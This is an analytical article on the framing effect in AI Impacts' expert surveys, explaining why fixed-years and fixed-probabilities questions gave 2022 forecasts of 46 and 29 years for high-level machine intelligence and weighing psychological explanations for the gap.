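# The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framing effect in the 2022 AI Impacts survey

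## What the survey asked and how answers became a date

In 2022 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asked machine learning researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports an aggregate forecast of 46 years from researchers who stated how likely this was by given years, and 29 years from those who stated how many years it would take to reach given probabilities.

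Both questions ask for the same belief, so the 17-year gap between the answers is a framing effect, meaning that it comes from how the questions are put rather than what they ask. The effect matters here because the survey is widely cited, including by writers at the New York Times, the Economist and Vox, and because its best-known date combines the answers to both questions.

### The sample and the definitions

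AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and kept almost all of the 2016 questions for 2022. For the 2022 edition, Katja Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun took the researchers who had published papers at the 2021 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and split them at random between their own survey and another team's. They then emailed everyone in their group whose address they could find, about 4,271 people. Between 12 June and 3 August 2022 they received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

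The main timing question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defined as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to disregard tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and consider whether machines could do the work, even if no employer used them. In their paper on the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) explain that they adapted this definition from an earlier survey in which a machine only had to match a typical human in most professions.

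Respondents to the HLMI question also had to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". Their forecasts therefore leave out the chance that, for example, a war halts research. Without this condition, the forecasts would presumably be somewhat later.

A separate block of questions concerns full automation of labor. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor arrives when this is true of every occupation. Before forecasting that date, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then of an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. This block omits the condition about scientific activity.

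Respondents in 2016 put full automation of labor much later than HLMI, even though the two milestones are similar on paper, since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. AI Impacts had not yet analysed the 2022 answers on full automation when it published its headline figure, so the figure covers only HLMI, and AI Impacts warned that it was probably low for that reason.

Each respondent received a random subset of the questions, so far fewer than 738 people answered any one question. AI Impacts expected each subset to take about 15 minutes. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) count 461 valid responses on HLMI in 2022 and 202 on full automation of labor. If the HLMI responses were split about evenly between the framings, the 46-year and 29-year forecasts each come from about 230 people.

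### Two ways of asking for one belief

The exported questionnaire, also titled *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), prints the two versions of the HLMI question one below the other:

- In the fixed-probabilities framing, the respondent reads "How many years until you expect" and fills in a number of years for a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of HLMI existing.
- In the fixed-years framing, the respondent reads "How likely is it that HLMI exists" and fills in a percentage for 10 years, 20 years and 40 years from now.

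Half the respondents received the fixed-years framing and half the fixed-probabilities framing. Each person saw only one framing throughout the survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say was to minimize confusion in the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. People who had taken an earlier survey got their old questions again, but those had also been randomly assigned. Random assignment rules out the simplest explanation of the gap, that researchers with late forecasts preferred one version of the question.

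The 40 in the fixed-years version is a mistake, which AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) attributes to a typo. The corresponding questions about occupations and full automation of labor use 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that the 40 was already in the first edition. Later editions kept it so that answers would stay comparable. The 2017 paper gives the years as 10, 25 and 50, but 25 does not appear in the printout, which is better evidence of what respondents saw.

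Both versions are used to estimate a cumulative distribution, a curve that shows the probability that the event will have happened by each future year. The curve can never fall, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents estimate how many years it will take to reach each of three given probabilities, while in the fixed-years framing they estimate the probability at each of three given dates.

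Suppose a researcher thinks that HLMI, as long as it has not arrived, has the same chance of arriving in every year, and puts the even-odds point 30 years away. The yearly chance is then about 2.3%. The probability of still being without HLMI halves every 30 years, so the probability that it has arrived within t years is

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/30).

Setting t to 10, 20 and 40 gives the researcher's answers in the fixed-years framing. For the fixed-probabilities framing the same equation has to run backwards, from a probability p to a number of years:

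t = 30 × log₂(1 / (1 − p)).

| Framing | Given in the question | This researcher's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-years | 10, 20 and 40 years | 21%, 37% and 60% |
| Fixed-probabilities | 10%, 50% and 90% | 4.6, 30 and 100 years |

All six points lie on one curve, so a researcher who holds this belief and reports it accurately has a median of 30 years under either framing. A large group of such researchers, each with a different median, would show no gap between the framings beyond chance variation. Grace and colleagues call the framings logically equivalent in this sense, but they add that three questions can only sample a curve, and the two framings sample it in different places.

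In the table, this researcher's fixed-probabilities answers range from under 5 years to 100 years and include the median. The fixed-years answers cover only 10 to 40 years, and the median has to be inferred from them.

A researcher who sees a 20% chance that HLMI never arrives can fill in the fixed-years boxes, but no finite number of years is correct for the 90% box. In 2023 some respondents typed "never" or "infinity" there. Grace and colleagues replaced such answers with 100,000,000 years and found that the exact figure made no difference to their analysis.

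### From three answers to a curve

Before calculating anything, AI Impacts removed stray text such as percent signs and dropped logically impossible answers, such as a probability that falls as the years increase. It also looked for people who seemed to have read the three boxes as shares of one total. Someone who entered 20%, 30% and 50% may have meant exactly that, or may have been dividing 100% between three periods, in which case they intended a much earlier forecast than the one recorded. AI Impacts discarded answers that added to 100% when the same person had also given impossible answers elsewhere.

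Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. These pairs cannot be averaged directly across the two framings, because one group gave years for fixed probabilities and the other gave probabilities for fixed years. Using a full curve for each respondent solves this problem, because every curve gives a probability at every date.

AI Impacts used a gamma distribution as the curve. Gamma distributions are a standard choice for waiting times and have two parameters, shape and scale. The shape determines whether the yearly chance of the event rises, falls or stays level as time passes without it, and the scale stretches the curve along the time axis. For the researcher with the 30-year median, the yearly chance stays level, so a gamma curve with a shape of 1 and a scale of about 43 years passes exactly through all six of that researcher's possible answers.

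Most people's answers are less obliging, and the computer looks for the closest curve by least squares. If a respondent's pairs are (t₁, p₁), (t₂, p₂) and (t₃, p₃), it chooses the shape and scale that make

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

as small as possible. The misses are differences in probability under both framings, even for respondents who supplied years.

AI Impacts then takes the mean of all the respondents' fitted probabilities for each future year. The resulting curve is the aggregate forecast, and the quoted number of years is the point at which it reaches 50%.

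Averaging probabilities can give a different result from averaging dates. If two researchers each believe in a constant yearly chance, one with a median of 10 years and the other with a median of 100, the mean of their medians is 55 years. Averaging their probabilities gives an aggregate forecast of 26 years, because by then the first researcher's probability is 84% and the second's is 16%, which average to 50%.

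A few enormous answers would dominate an average of the dates. In the 2023 data, the mean answer to the 90% question about HLMI was roughly 457,000 years, while the median was 50 years. Averaging probabilities limits how far any one respondent can pull the result, because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

Applying this procedure to each framing separately gives 46 years for fixed-years and 29 for fixed-probabilities. Applying it to all the responses together gives the published headline figure of 36.6 years, which AI Impacts rounded to 37 and reported as the year 2059. The pooled figure had to fall between the other two. At 29 years, only the fixed-probabilities curve has reached 50%, so the average of the two curves is still below 50%. By 46 years, the fixed-years curve has reached 50% and the other has passed it, so the average is above 50%.

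AI Impacts got the 37-year forecast by pooling answers from the two framings, and neither group of respondents produced that figure. It pooled them because, as Grace and colleagues wrote of the 2016 data, there was no clear guidance on which framing was more accurate. Small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved the 2022 survey's result to 2060.

### What the fitted curves can distort

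A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through any two sensible points, but generally not through three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked how well such curves fit the 2023 answers. The typical fit was acceptable, but Adamczewski informally judged more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor. In the poor fits, the curve ran close to two of the points and missed the third badly. In the examples, the missed point was always the 10% or the 90% answer, never the 50% answer.

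One respondent gave a probability of 90% after 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Least-squares fitting penalizes this ten-point miss no more than a miss from 50% to 60%, even though the odds differ by a factor of 777.

Adamczewski then repeated the analysis with a scoring rule that penalizes such misses heavily, with other standard families of curves, and with flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. The aggregate forecast hardly changed, probably because most of the original fits were good enough, although Adamczewski admits not fully understanding why the effect is so small. Using the median of the respondents' curves instead of the mean changed the forecast much more than using a different type of curve.

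This is reassuring about the gamma distribution, with one reservation for 2022. In the 2023 data, the fixed-years forecast reached 50% after 34 years, within the range the question covered. In 2022 it reached 50% after 46 years, six years beyond the last date in the question. If the question had asked about 50 years, as AI Impacts intended, the answers would have covered that date. Instead, the 46-year figure depends on how the gamma curves continue past the final answer. That makes it less reliable than the fixed-probabilities figure of 29 years, which comes from people who named their 50% date directly. The fitting is still unlikely to have created the gap between the two figures, since the unprocessed answers from 2016 already show one.

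## The size of the gap in 2016, 2022 and 2023

### The unprocessed answers from 2016

The 2016 answers can show a gap without fitted curves because a median in one framing implies a median in the other. Suppose the median answer to the 50% question is 40 years. At least half of the respondents then named 40 years or less, so they give HLMI at least a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years. At least half named 40 years or more, so they give it at most a 50% chance. If the same people were asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years and answered consistently, their median answer would be 50%.

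In 2016, the fixed-probabilities group's median answer for a 50% chance was 40 years. The fixed-years group was a random half of the same population, so its median probability for 40 years should have been close to 50%, but AI Impacts reports that it was 30%. The framings also differed at the low end of the curve, where the median respondent reached a 10% chance after 15 years with fixed probabilities and after 20 years with fixed years.

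The occupation questions allow eight more comparisons, where the median number of years in one framing happens to match a date given in the other.

| Milestone (2016) | Years ahead | Median probability, fixed-probabilities | Median probability, fixed-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 30% |
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Surgeon | 50 | 90% | 50% |
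| Retail salesperson | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| An occupation expected to be among the last | 50 | 10% | 3.5% |
| Full automation of labor | 50 | 10% | 3% |

The fixed-years answer is lower in eight of the nine rows, the exception being truck drivers at ten years. AI Impacts was therefore nearly right to write that this framing "universally" gives later timelines. The eight occupation rows are weaker evidence than they look, because the same people answered all those questions one after another. Only 97 people answered the question on full automation, roughly 50 in each framing.

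Before surveying researchers, AI Impacts tried the questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online jobs, and most of the questions showed the same effect. This suggests that the effect is not limited to machine learning researchers, though AI Impacts reports only the direction of the Mechanical Turk result, not its size.

In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues also estimated the effect with a regression. They took the logarithm of each respondent's median number of years until HLMI and modelled it on the framing, along with the respondent's region, gender, citations and seniority. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities framing was −0.34, with a standard error of 0.17 and a p-value of 0.044. Assuming that the model codes framing as 0 or 1, the fixed-probabilities framing multiplies the number of years by

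e^(−0.34) ≈ 0.71,

which makes the forecast about 29% shorter. The 95% interval runs from about 1% shorter to 49% shorter, so this regression alone barely rules out an effect of zero.

In the same 2016 model, the coefficient for undergraduate region is much larger than the one for framing. Researchers who had been undergraduates in North America expected HLMI to take nearly three times as long as those who had been undergraduates in Asia. Random assignment should have spread the regions evenly across the framings, and the regression adjusts for any remaining imbalance.

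### 46 against 29, then 34 against 17

The 2022 figures come from the blog post Grace published on 4 August 2022, the day after the last responses arrived. For 2023, Grace and colleagues report the same split from 1,714 answers on HLMI, nearly four times as many as in 2022.

| Survey | Fixed-years | Fixed-probabilities | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 46 years | 29 years | 17 years | 1.6 |
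| 2023 | 34 years | 17 years | 17 years | 2.0 |

Both forecasts fell by 12 years between the surveys, so the difference stayed at 17 years. The ratio rose because the same difference is larger relative to the shorter forecasts. Whether the effect grew therefore depends on which measure is used.

Neither source gives an interval for the gap, but the 2016 regression allows a rough estimate. If forecasts varied between people about as much in 2022 as in 2016, the larger sample would reduce the standard error on the log scale from 0.17 to about 0.13, giving the ratio of 1.6 a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 2.0. The same calculation for 2023 gives about 1.8 to 2.3. These intervals overlap, and the rise in the ratio could easily be chance. The estimate is crude because it assumes that an aggregate forecast varies from sample to sample in the same way as a typical individual's median. Still, it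 suggests that the 2022 gap is too large to be due to chance in how people were assigned to groups.

In both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the gap is also larger than the change over time for which the survey is best known. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the pooled date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. That shift does not depend on the framing, because both groups' forecasts became shorter. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years, is shorter than the pooled 2022 forecast of 37 years.

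The 2022 result is the weaker of the two. Grace presented it as preliminary and said she had not yet looked for the effect in the other questions, so the result covers only HLMI. The later corrections that moved the pooled forecast by a year could have moved the 46 and the 29 by a similar amount. Grace released the anonymized answers, which anyone could use to calculate a proper interval.

Another weakness is that returning respondents kept their 2016 version of the questions. This would distort the gap only if the version someone saw in 2016 affected whether they took part in 2022. For example, if the fixed-years questions had discouraged people with short timelines from returning, those people would be missing from the fixed-years group in 2022 and its forecast would be too late. There is no particular reason to expect this, and most of the people invited in 2022 had probably not taken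 part before.

### The 2023 answers without curves

Adamczewski published the medians of the unprocessed 2023 answers, so the 2016 comparison can be repeated on a sample several times larger. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. In the fixed-years framing, the median answers were a 10%, 30% and 50% chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

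The two framings can be compared directly at two of these points. The median respondent reached a 10% chance after 5 years in the fixed-probabilities framing and 10 years in the fixed-years framing, and a 50% chance after 20 and 40 years respectively. Both gaps are a factor of two, as is the gap between the fitted forecasts of 17 and 34 years, so curve fitting cannot have produced the 2023 gap. The framings can't be compared at the 90% point because the fixed-years question stopped at 40 years, where the median answer was only 50%.

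Adamczewski also gives the 15th and 85th percentiles of the answers, and the reasoning about medians applies to them too. They show whether the gap comes from a few respondents with unusual views or appears across the whole group.

| HLMI in 2023 | Fixed-probabilities | Fixed-years |
|---|---|---|
| Median respondent reaches 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| Median respondent reaches 50% | 20 years | 40 years |
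| Respondent at the early end (15th percentile) reaches 50% | 7 years | 10 years |
| Respondent at the late end (85th percentile) reaches 10% | 20 years | 40 years |

Forecasts were later in the fixed-years framing both among people who expect HLMI soon and among people who expect it late. The ratio between the two framings is smallest among those who expect it soonest, but the answers are so heavily rounded that the gap between 1.4 and 2 is weak evidence of a real difference.

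For full automation of labor, the 2023 medians were 40, 70 and 100 years in the fixed-probabilities framing, and 0%, 2% and 10% for 10, 20 and 50 years in the fixed-years framing. The medians can be compared directly only at 10%, which corresponds to 40 years in the fixed-probabilities framing and 50 in the fixed-years framing, a smaller gap than for HLMI. At the early end of opinion, both groups gave a 10% chance after ten years, but their answers differed at higher probabilities. The chance after 20 years was 50% in the fixed-probabilities framing and 30% in the fixed-years framing.

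The framing effect is much smaller than the difference between asking about tasks and asking about occupations. In 2023 the pooled forecast for full automation of labor was 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for HLMI. In 2022 Grace was referring to the difference between tasks and occupations when she wrote of a "bigger framing effect" still to check.

The gap is very large for some occupations. For retail salespeople, the median fixed-years respondent in 2023 gave a 50% chance of automation within 20 years. In the fixed-probabilities group, only about 15% of people thought it would take 20 years or more to reach a 50% chance.

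### The 32 narrow tasks of 2016

Grace and colleagues write that the fixed-years framing produces "systematically later predictions". The narrow tasks in the 2016 survey are a good test of this because there were 32, ranging from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. Each researcher forecast when four randomly assigned tasks would be feasible, meaning that a well-resourced lab could build a system to do them within a year. In the fixed-years framing, the dates were 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

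For fifteen of the tasks, the fixed-probabilities group gave a median of exactly 10 years for a 50% chance. If the framings agreed, the fixed-years group would have given each of these tasks a median probability of about 50% at 10 years. Its median was below 50% for seven of them, 50% for five and above 50% for three. Someone who compared the framings on only ten or so tasks at the 10-year point could reasonably doubt that the effect exists.

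The answers near certainty are much more one-sided. For six tasks, the fixed-probabilities group's median date for a 90% chance was 10 years away. The fixed-years group gave all six a lower probability at that date, with medians between 40% and 70%. For another eight tasks, the median date for a 90% chance was 20 years away, and the fixed-years group gave seven of them a lower probability at that date. The following count also includes the few remaining tasks whose dates match.

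| Fixed-probabilities point | Tasks with a matching date | Fixed-years probability lower | Equal | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 17 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 90% | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |

If each task were equally likely to fall either way, a split as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur about once in 240 tries, and one as uneven as 8 to 3 more than a fifth of the time. Because each respondent judged several tasks, the tasks are not fully independent and both splits are somewhat less surprising than these figures suggest, but the contrast between the rows is still clear. On the narrow tasks, the two groups roughly agreed about when a task would become as likely as not, but disagreed about when it would become nearly certain.

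One example is a system that sorts images of unfamiliar objects into classes after training on different classes. The fixed-probabilities group's median estimate was a 90% chance of this within 6.5 years, while the fixed-years group gave it a 50% chance within 10 years and 75% within 20. The gap was even wider for a program that could beat the best Go players after training on no more games than a human champion has played. The fixed-probabilities group gave this a 90% chance within 19.5 years, while the fixed-years group gave it a 25% chance within 20.

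Results for individual tasks like these are unreliable because few people answered each one. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) lists the 2016 answers for 20 of the tasks, with medians based on 10 to 29 people each. In groups that small, replacing one or two respondents can move a median from 50% to 40%. The count across tasks is more reliable than the result for any single task.

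The 2017 paper reports framing effects in all of the prediction questions, while AI Impacts writes on its own results page that people gave later forecasts for "most" of the tasks and occupations. The count fits "most" better, though for the tasks this depends heavily on the 90% answers.

### A separate survey in 2019

Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019 using both framings. They asked most respondents about a less demanding milestone, reached when machines can perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Because of this and other changes in wording, AI Impacts considers much of their data not directly comparable with its own. The two framings can still be compared within the 2019 survey, since both groups saw the same definition.

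The framing effect appeared again in a regression on 289 respondents, where the coefficient for the fixed-probabilities framing was −0.57, with a standard error of 0.20. Because the outcome is a logarithm, this means the framing made timelines about 43% shorter (1 − e^(−0.57)), with a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 61%. Zhang and colleagues incorrectly describe the effect as 57%.

They also ask anyone who cites the result to mention that it would not remain statistically significant after correcting for testing many variables at once. That caution matters most for the variables they included without firm expectations. It matters less for framing, because they assigned it at random and the 2016 survey had already found an effect in the same direction.

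AI Impacts also asked people who had taken the 2016 survey the original HLMI question again, in the same framing they had seen before. Among the 27 people in the fixed-probabilities group, the median answer for when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI was 40 years. Among the 22 in the fixed-years group, the median probability of HLMI within 40 years was 10%. It would have been 50% if the two groups' answers had been consistent.

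These returning respondents also make it harder to use the surveys to track changes in opinion. The fixed-years group had become more sceptical since 2016, when its median probability for 40 years was 22% (p = 0.03 for the change in its answers), while the fixed-probabilities group showed no detectable change (p = 0.86). Whether researchers appeared to have changed their minds therefore depended on which version of the question they were asked. The groups are small enough that this difference could be due to chance, and in 2023 answers to both framings moved in the same direction.

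The pattern from 2016 did not appear for the narrow tasks in the 2019 survey. For nine tasks, the fixed-probabilities group's median date for a 50% chance was 5 or 10 years away, and the fixed-years group was asked about those same dates. The fixed-years group gave a probability above 50% for six of these tasks and below 50% for three, so its forecasts were more often earlier. Six tasks had a 90% median of 10 years, and the fixed-years probability was below 90% for three, above it for two and equal for one. Five tasks had a 10% median of 5 years, and the fixed-years group gave four of them a higher probability, between 20% and 50%.

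Each of these medians again comes from a small group of 11 to 26 people. Zhang and colleagues also changed the question in two ways. First, they asked when a task would be achieved and made public, whereas the 2016 survey asked when it would be feasible. This change applied to both framings, so it does not obviously explain why the gap between them disappeared. Second, they asked the fixed-years group about tasks 1, 5 and 10 years ahead instead of 10, 20 and 50, a change that affected only that group.

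## Why equivalent questions get different answers

AI Impacts has measured the framing effect in three surveys but has not tested what causes it. In the 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues say that forecasting researchers had already documented differences between the two ways of asking, and cite work by Thomas Wallsten, Joe Tidwell and others. In the paper on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues add that framing probably matters more when a question is complex.

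Psychologists have compared these two kinds of question since the 1970s, using quantities such as distances, share prices and exchange rates. Their experiments suggest several explanations for the gap, which predict different patterns of answers. These explanations may not apply to AI researchers, because the experiments used other participants and questions.

### A laboratory version of the survey

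Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes the experiment that most closely matches the survey's design. The experiment covered 24 quantities with definite answers, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each quantity, participants in one group named a number that had either a 10% or a 90% chance of being above the true figure. They started from a probability and supplied a number, as in the fixed-probabilities framing. A second group saw the first group's median numbers and judged the odds that each was above the true figure, as in the fixed-years framing.

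The first group put the chance at 90%, so the second group would have answered with odds of 9 to 1 if the two had been consistent. Its median answer was 3 to 1, or about 75%. The 2016 survey found the same two percentages for the automation of truck drivers within 20 years.

The first group's answers implied a 10% chance for events that happened 24% of the time, so that group was overconfident. The second group gave an average probability of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time, so it was too cautious.

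Tversky and Kahneman attribute the difference to where people start. Someone asked for a number starts from a best estimate and adjusts too little. Someone asked for a probability may start from even odds, or from the number in the question, and also adjust too little.

That is one of several possible causes of the survey gap. The table shows whether each would make the fixed-years forecast earlier or later than the fixed-probabilities forecast at three points on the curve. The last two rows give the pattern in the survey answers.

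| Explanation | 10% point | 50% point | 90% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents make intervals too narrow | Earlier | No gap | Later |
| Respondents start from even odds | Earlier | No gap | Later |
| Respondents start from a low probability | Later | Later | Later |
| Respondents read the boxes as shares of 100% | No gap in the first box | Later | Later |
| *HLMI, 2016 and 2023* | Later | Later | No comparison possible |
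| *Narrow tasks, 2016* | Too few tasks to tell | Small gap | Later |

### Intervals that are too narrow

In the fixed-probabilities framing, the 10% and 90% dates are the ends of an interval that should contain the true date 80% of the time. People usually make such intervals too narrow. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* calls this one of the most pervasive findings about interval estimates, and lists studies that found it in real forecasts and general-knowledge questions. In most of the research that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, about 30% of true values fell outside intervals that should have missed only 2%. Sophisticated participants had the bias too, so training in machine learning is unlikely to remove it.

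People's intervals seem to be too narrow largely because they have to produce the intervals themselves. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) reports two experiments in which overconfidence almost disappeared when participants instead judged the probability that the same intervals contained the quantity.

This explanation fits the 2016 results for narrow tasks well, since the two groups of researchers differed mainly at the 90% point. It also fits part of the gap for occupations, though some of those differences are larger than the one Tversky and Kahneman found in the laboratory. For surgeons, one framing gave a 90% chance within 50 years and the other gave 50%, well below the 75% that the laboratory result would suggest.

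Overly narrow intervals do not fit the HLMI results. They would make the 10% date too late, so the fixed-probabilities group should have put the 10% point later than the fixed-years group did. It put it earlier in both 2016 and 2023. The two groups also differed widely at the 50% point, where narrow intervals should make no difference.

A variant of the idea explains the results slightly better. The questionnaire lists the 10% box first, and some respondents may choose that date and then move later from it to reach their 50% and 90% dates. If they don't move far enough, their 50% date will be too early, and their 90% date will be too early by even more. That could explain the gap in the middle of the HLMI curve, but not the gap at 10%.

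### The numbers in the question

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of United Nations countries that were African was above or below the number on the wheel. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw a 10 and 45% in the group that saw a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

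The fixed-years question gives respondents three numbers, which might anchor their ideas of when HLMI would arrive. Anchoring would pull forecasts towards the next 10 to 40 years, making them later for tasks only a few years away, as the survey gap requires, but earlier for distant milestones. In 2016, however, the fixed-years question produced later forecasts for a distant milestone, the automation of AI researchers. The median fixed-probabilities respondent gave it a 50% chance of happening within 50 years, while the median fixed-years respondent gave it a 10% chance.

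The order of the dates may matter more than the dates themselves. A respondent who is unsure might enter a low probability in the first box, a medium one in the second and a high one in the third, whatever the years. For narrow tasks, 10 years was the first box in the 2016 survey and the last in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues. This habit would give 10 years a low probability in 2016 and a high one in 2019, which would help explain why the gap for narrow tasks disappeared between the surveys. The evidence is weak because the groups were small and the wording of the question also changed.

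### Spreading probability or starting low

Partition dependence is a related bias, in which a person's probabilities depend on how the question divides up the possibilities. People with little to go on tend to give each part a similar share. *Evaluating Methods for Modeling and Aggregating Continuous Distributions of Forecaster Belief*, a University of Maryland dissertation that Wallsten co-supervised, studied forecasts of when events would happen. Individual forecasters did better with the same fixed dates each time than with random ones, but combined forecasts were better when different people got different dates, possibly because errors from any one set of dates then averaged out. AI Impacts gives everyone in the fixed-years group the same dates, so any error of this kind would remain in the average.

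For HLMI, though, the error should go in the wrong direction. The three dates divide the future into four periods: the first 10 years, the next 10, the 20 after that, and everything later. Dividing probability equally among these periods would give HLMI a 25% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 75% within 40. If "never" counts as a fifth possibility, the answers become 20%, 40% and 60%. The median HLMI answers in 2023 were lower than both sets of figures at every date, and the median answers for full automation of labor were far lower.

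Another possible explanation is that people asked about something as unfamiliar as a machine that can do every task start from a probability near zero and raise it too little. This would lower the fixed-years answers at every date, and it is the only explanation in the table that matches the whole HLMI pattern. It could also account for the very low answers about full automation. However, it comes close to restating the result, and none of the experiments above measured such a starting point.

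AI Impacts could use existing answers to partly test whether unfamiliarity causes the gap. The 2016 survey asked how much respondents had thought about when HLMI would be developed. According to Grace and colleagues, 33% answered "very little" or "a little", and 39% answered "a lot" or "a great deal". If unfamiliarity is the cause, the gap should be larger in the first group. Splitting the sample this way would leave few people in each framing, so only a large difference would show up.

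### Reading the boxes as shares

Someone who enters 20%, 30% and 50% in the fixed-years boxes as shares of a total means that HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, but the survey records a 50% chance within 40 years. This misreading doubles the number of years in their forecast. The gap between the two framings in 2023 was also twofold, but the misreading would explain all of it only if most of the fixed-years group made the same mistake.

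Respondents could have picked up this reading from another question in the survey. That question, which AI Impacts reproduces in its account of the 2022 results, asks them to divide 100% between five possible effects of HLMI on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. In 2016 it generally came after the HLMI timing question and before the narrow tasks. If respondents had carried over the habit of dividing 100%, the gap between the two framings should be larger for the tasks than for HLMI, but at the 50% point it is smaller.

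The cleaning rules catch only some of these answers. If someone misread the question but gave shares that always rise, their answers stay in the data unless they also gave impossible answers elsewhere.

Respondents who divided 100% between the three boxes can lower the fixed-years answers only so far. If their numbers never fall from one box to the next, the last must be at least 33. In 2016 the median probability of HLMI within 40 years was 30%, so at least half of the fixed-years group gave 30% or less. None of them can have been dividing 100% between the boxes, unless their numbers fell. The first box is also a problem for this explanation, because the share for the first 10 years is the same as the probability of HLMI within 10 years. Someone who misread the question could therefore still fill in that box correctly, but in 2023 the fixed-years group's answers there already implied a later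 arrival of HLMI.

Someone might also make a milder mistake that is harder to rule out, giving a separate probability for each period without trying to reach 100%. For example, they might answer 5%, 10% and 15%, leaving 70% for later or never. The survey would then record a 15% chance within 40 years when the person meant 30%. Nothing in these answers looks wrong, so the cleaning rules can't remove them.

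The rules for dropping answers may also widen the gap slightly. Respondents who mistakenly divide 100% among the years will tend to enter falling shares, such as 60%, 30% and 10%, if they expect HLMI soon, and AI Impacts will drop their answers. Those who expect it late will enter rising shares, and AI Impacts will keep their answers. The fixed-years group then loses some of the people who expect HLMI soonest. AI Impacts could check how much this matters by reporting how many answers it dropped in each framing.

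People can also misunderstand questions that give a probability and ask for a value. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) asked 1,147 people to forecast quantities such as the dollar's closing value in Russian rubles on a given day. In one format, participants named values for five fixed probabilities from 5% to 95%. In the other, they divided 100% between five ranges of values. Some of the values in the first format ran in reverse order, or rose and then fell like a bell curve. The preprint reports that errors and signs of confusion were more common in the first format than in the second. In an experiment with a probability wheel, answers were likewise slightly more orderly and accurate when participants judged the probabilities of fixed values.

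Zhu and colleagues found that people's accuracy was more consistent across surveys when they named values than when they divided up probabilities. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys was 0.58 in the first format and 0.26 in the second. The researchers used simulations to trace part of the difference to how the probability format was scored. The greater consistency is useful for identifying good forecasters, but it does not explain why one framing gives later dates, because inconsistency alone would scatter answers in both directions.

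### From distances to open-ended dates

The distance between two cities certainly exists, and participants can usually think of values that are clearly too low or too high. The arrival date of HLMI has no comparable upper limit, and researchers who doubt that HLMI will ever arrive may have no correct date for the 90% box, or even the 50% box. If they enter a finite number in the fixed-probabilities boxes instead of "never", their answers will imply an earlier arrival than they believe is likely. This widens the gap at the high end, an effect that the experiment on distances could not have detected.

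The lack of an upper limit also affects the fitted curves. The dissertation *Evaluating Methods for Modeling and Aggregating Continuous Distributions of Forecaster Belief* found that results varied greatly with the choice of model, particularly when events happened long after the last date in the question, and it warns against treating such forecasts as the crowd's belief. In its experiments, gamma curves matched people's answers more closely than simpler exponential curves but gave less accurate forecasts, probably because they also matched errors in the answers. Part of the 2022 difference between 46 and 29 years could therefore come from the modelling, although the medians show a gap without it.

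The experimenters also chose the numbers differently. Tversky and Kahneman gave their second group values that the first group had placed near the edge of what was plausible. AI Impacts uses the same few dates for almost every milestone, so 10 years may be very late for one task and implausibly early for another. The laboratory result of 90% against 75% is a rough guide to the size of the effect at the edges of the plausible range, but is little help in predicting the effect in the middle.

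### An experiment that could separate the explanations

AI Impacts could test explanations for the framing effect by randomly varying the years in the fixed-years question. One group could be asked about 5, 10 and 20 years, another about 10, 20 and 40, and a third about 20, 50 and 100. All three would give a probability for 20 years, in the last, middle and first box respectively. If people simply enter a small, a medium and a large number, this probability should fall from the first group to the third. If they give a separate probability for each period, it should be higher in the third group, because only that group's 20-year box covers the whole 20 years. If the effect comes from narrow intervals or a low starting point, the probability should be about the same in all three groups.

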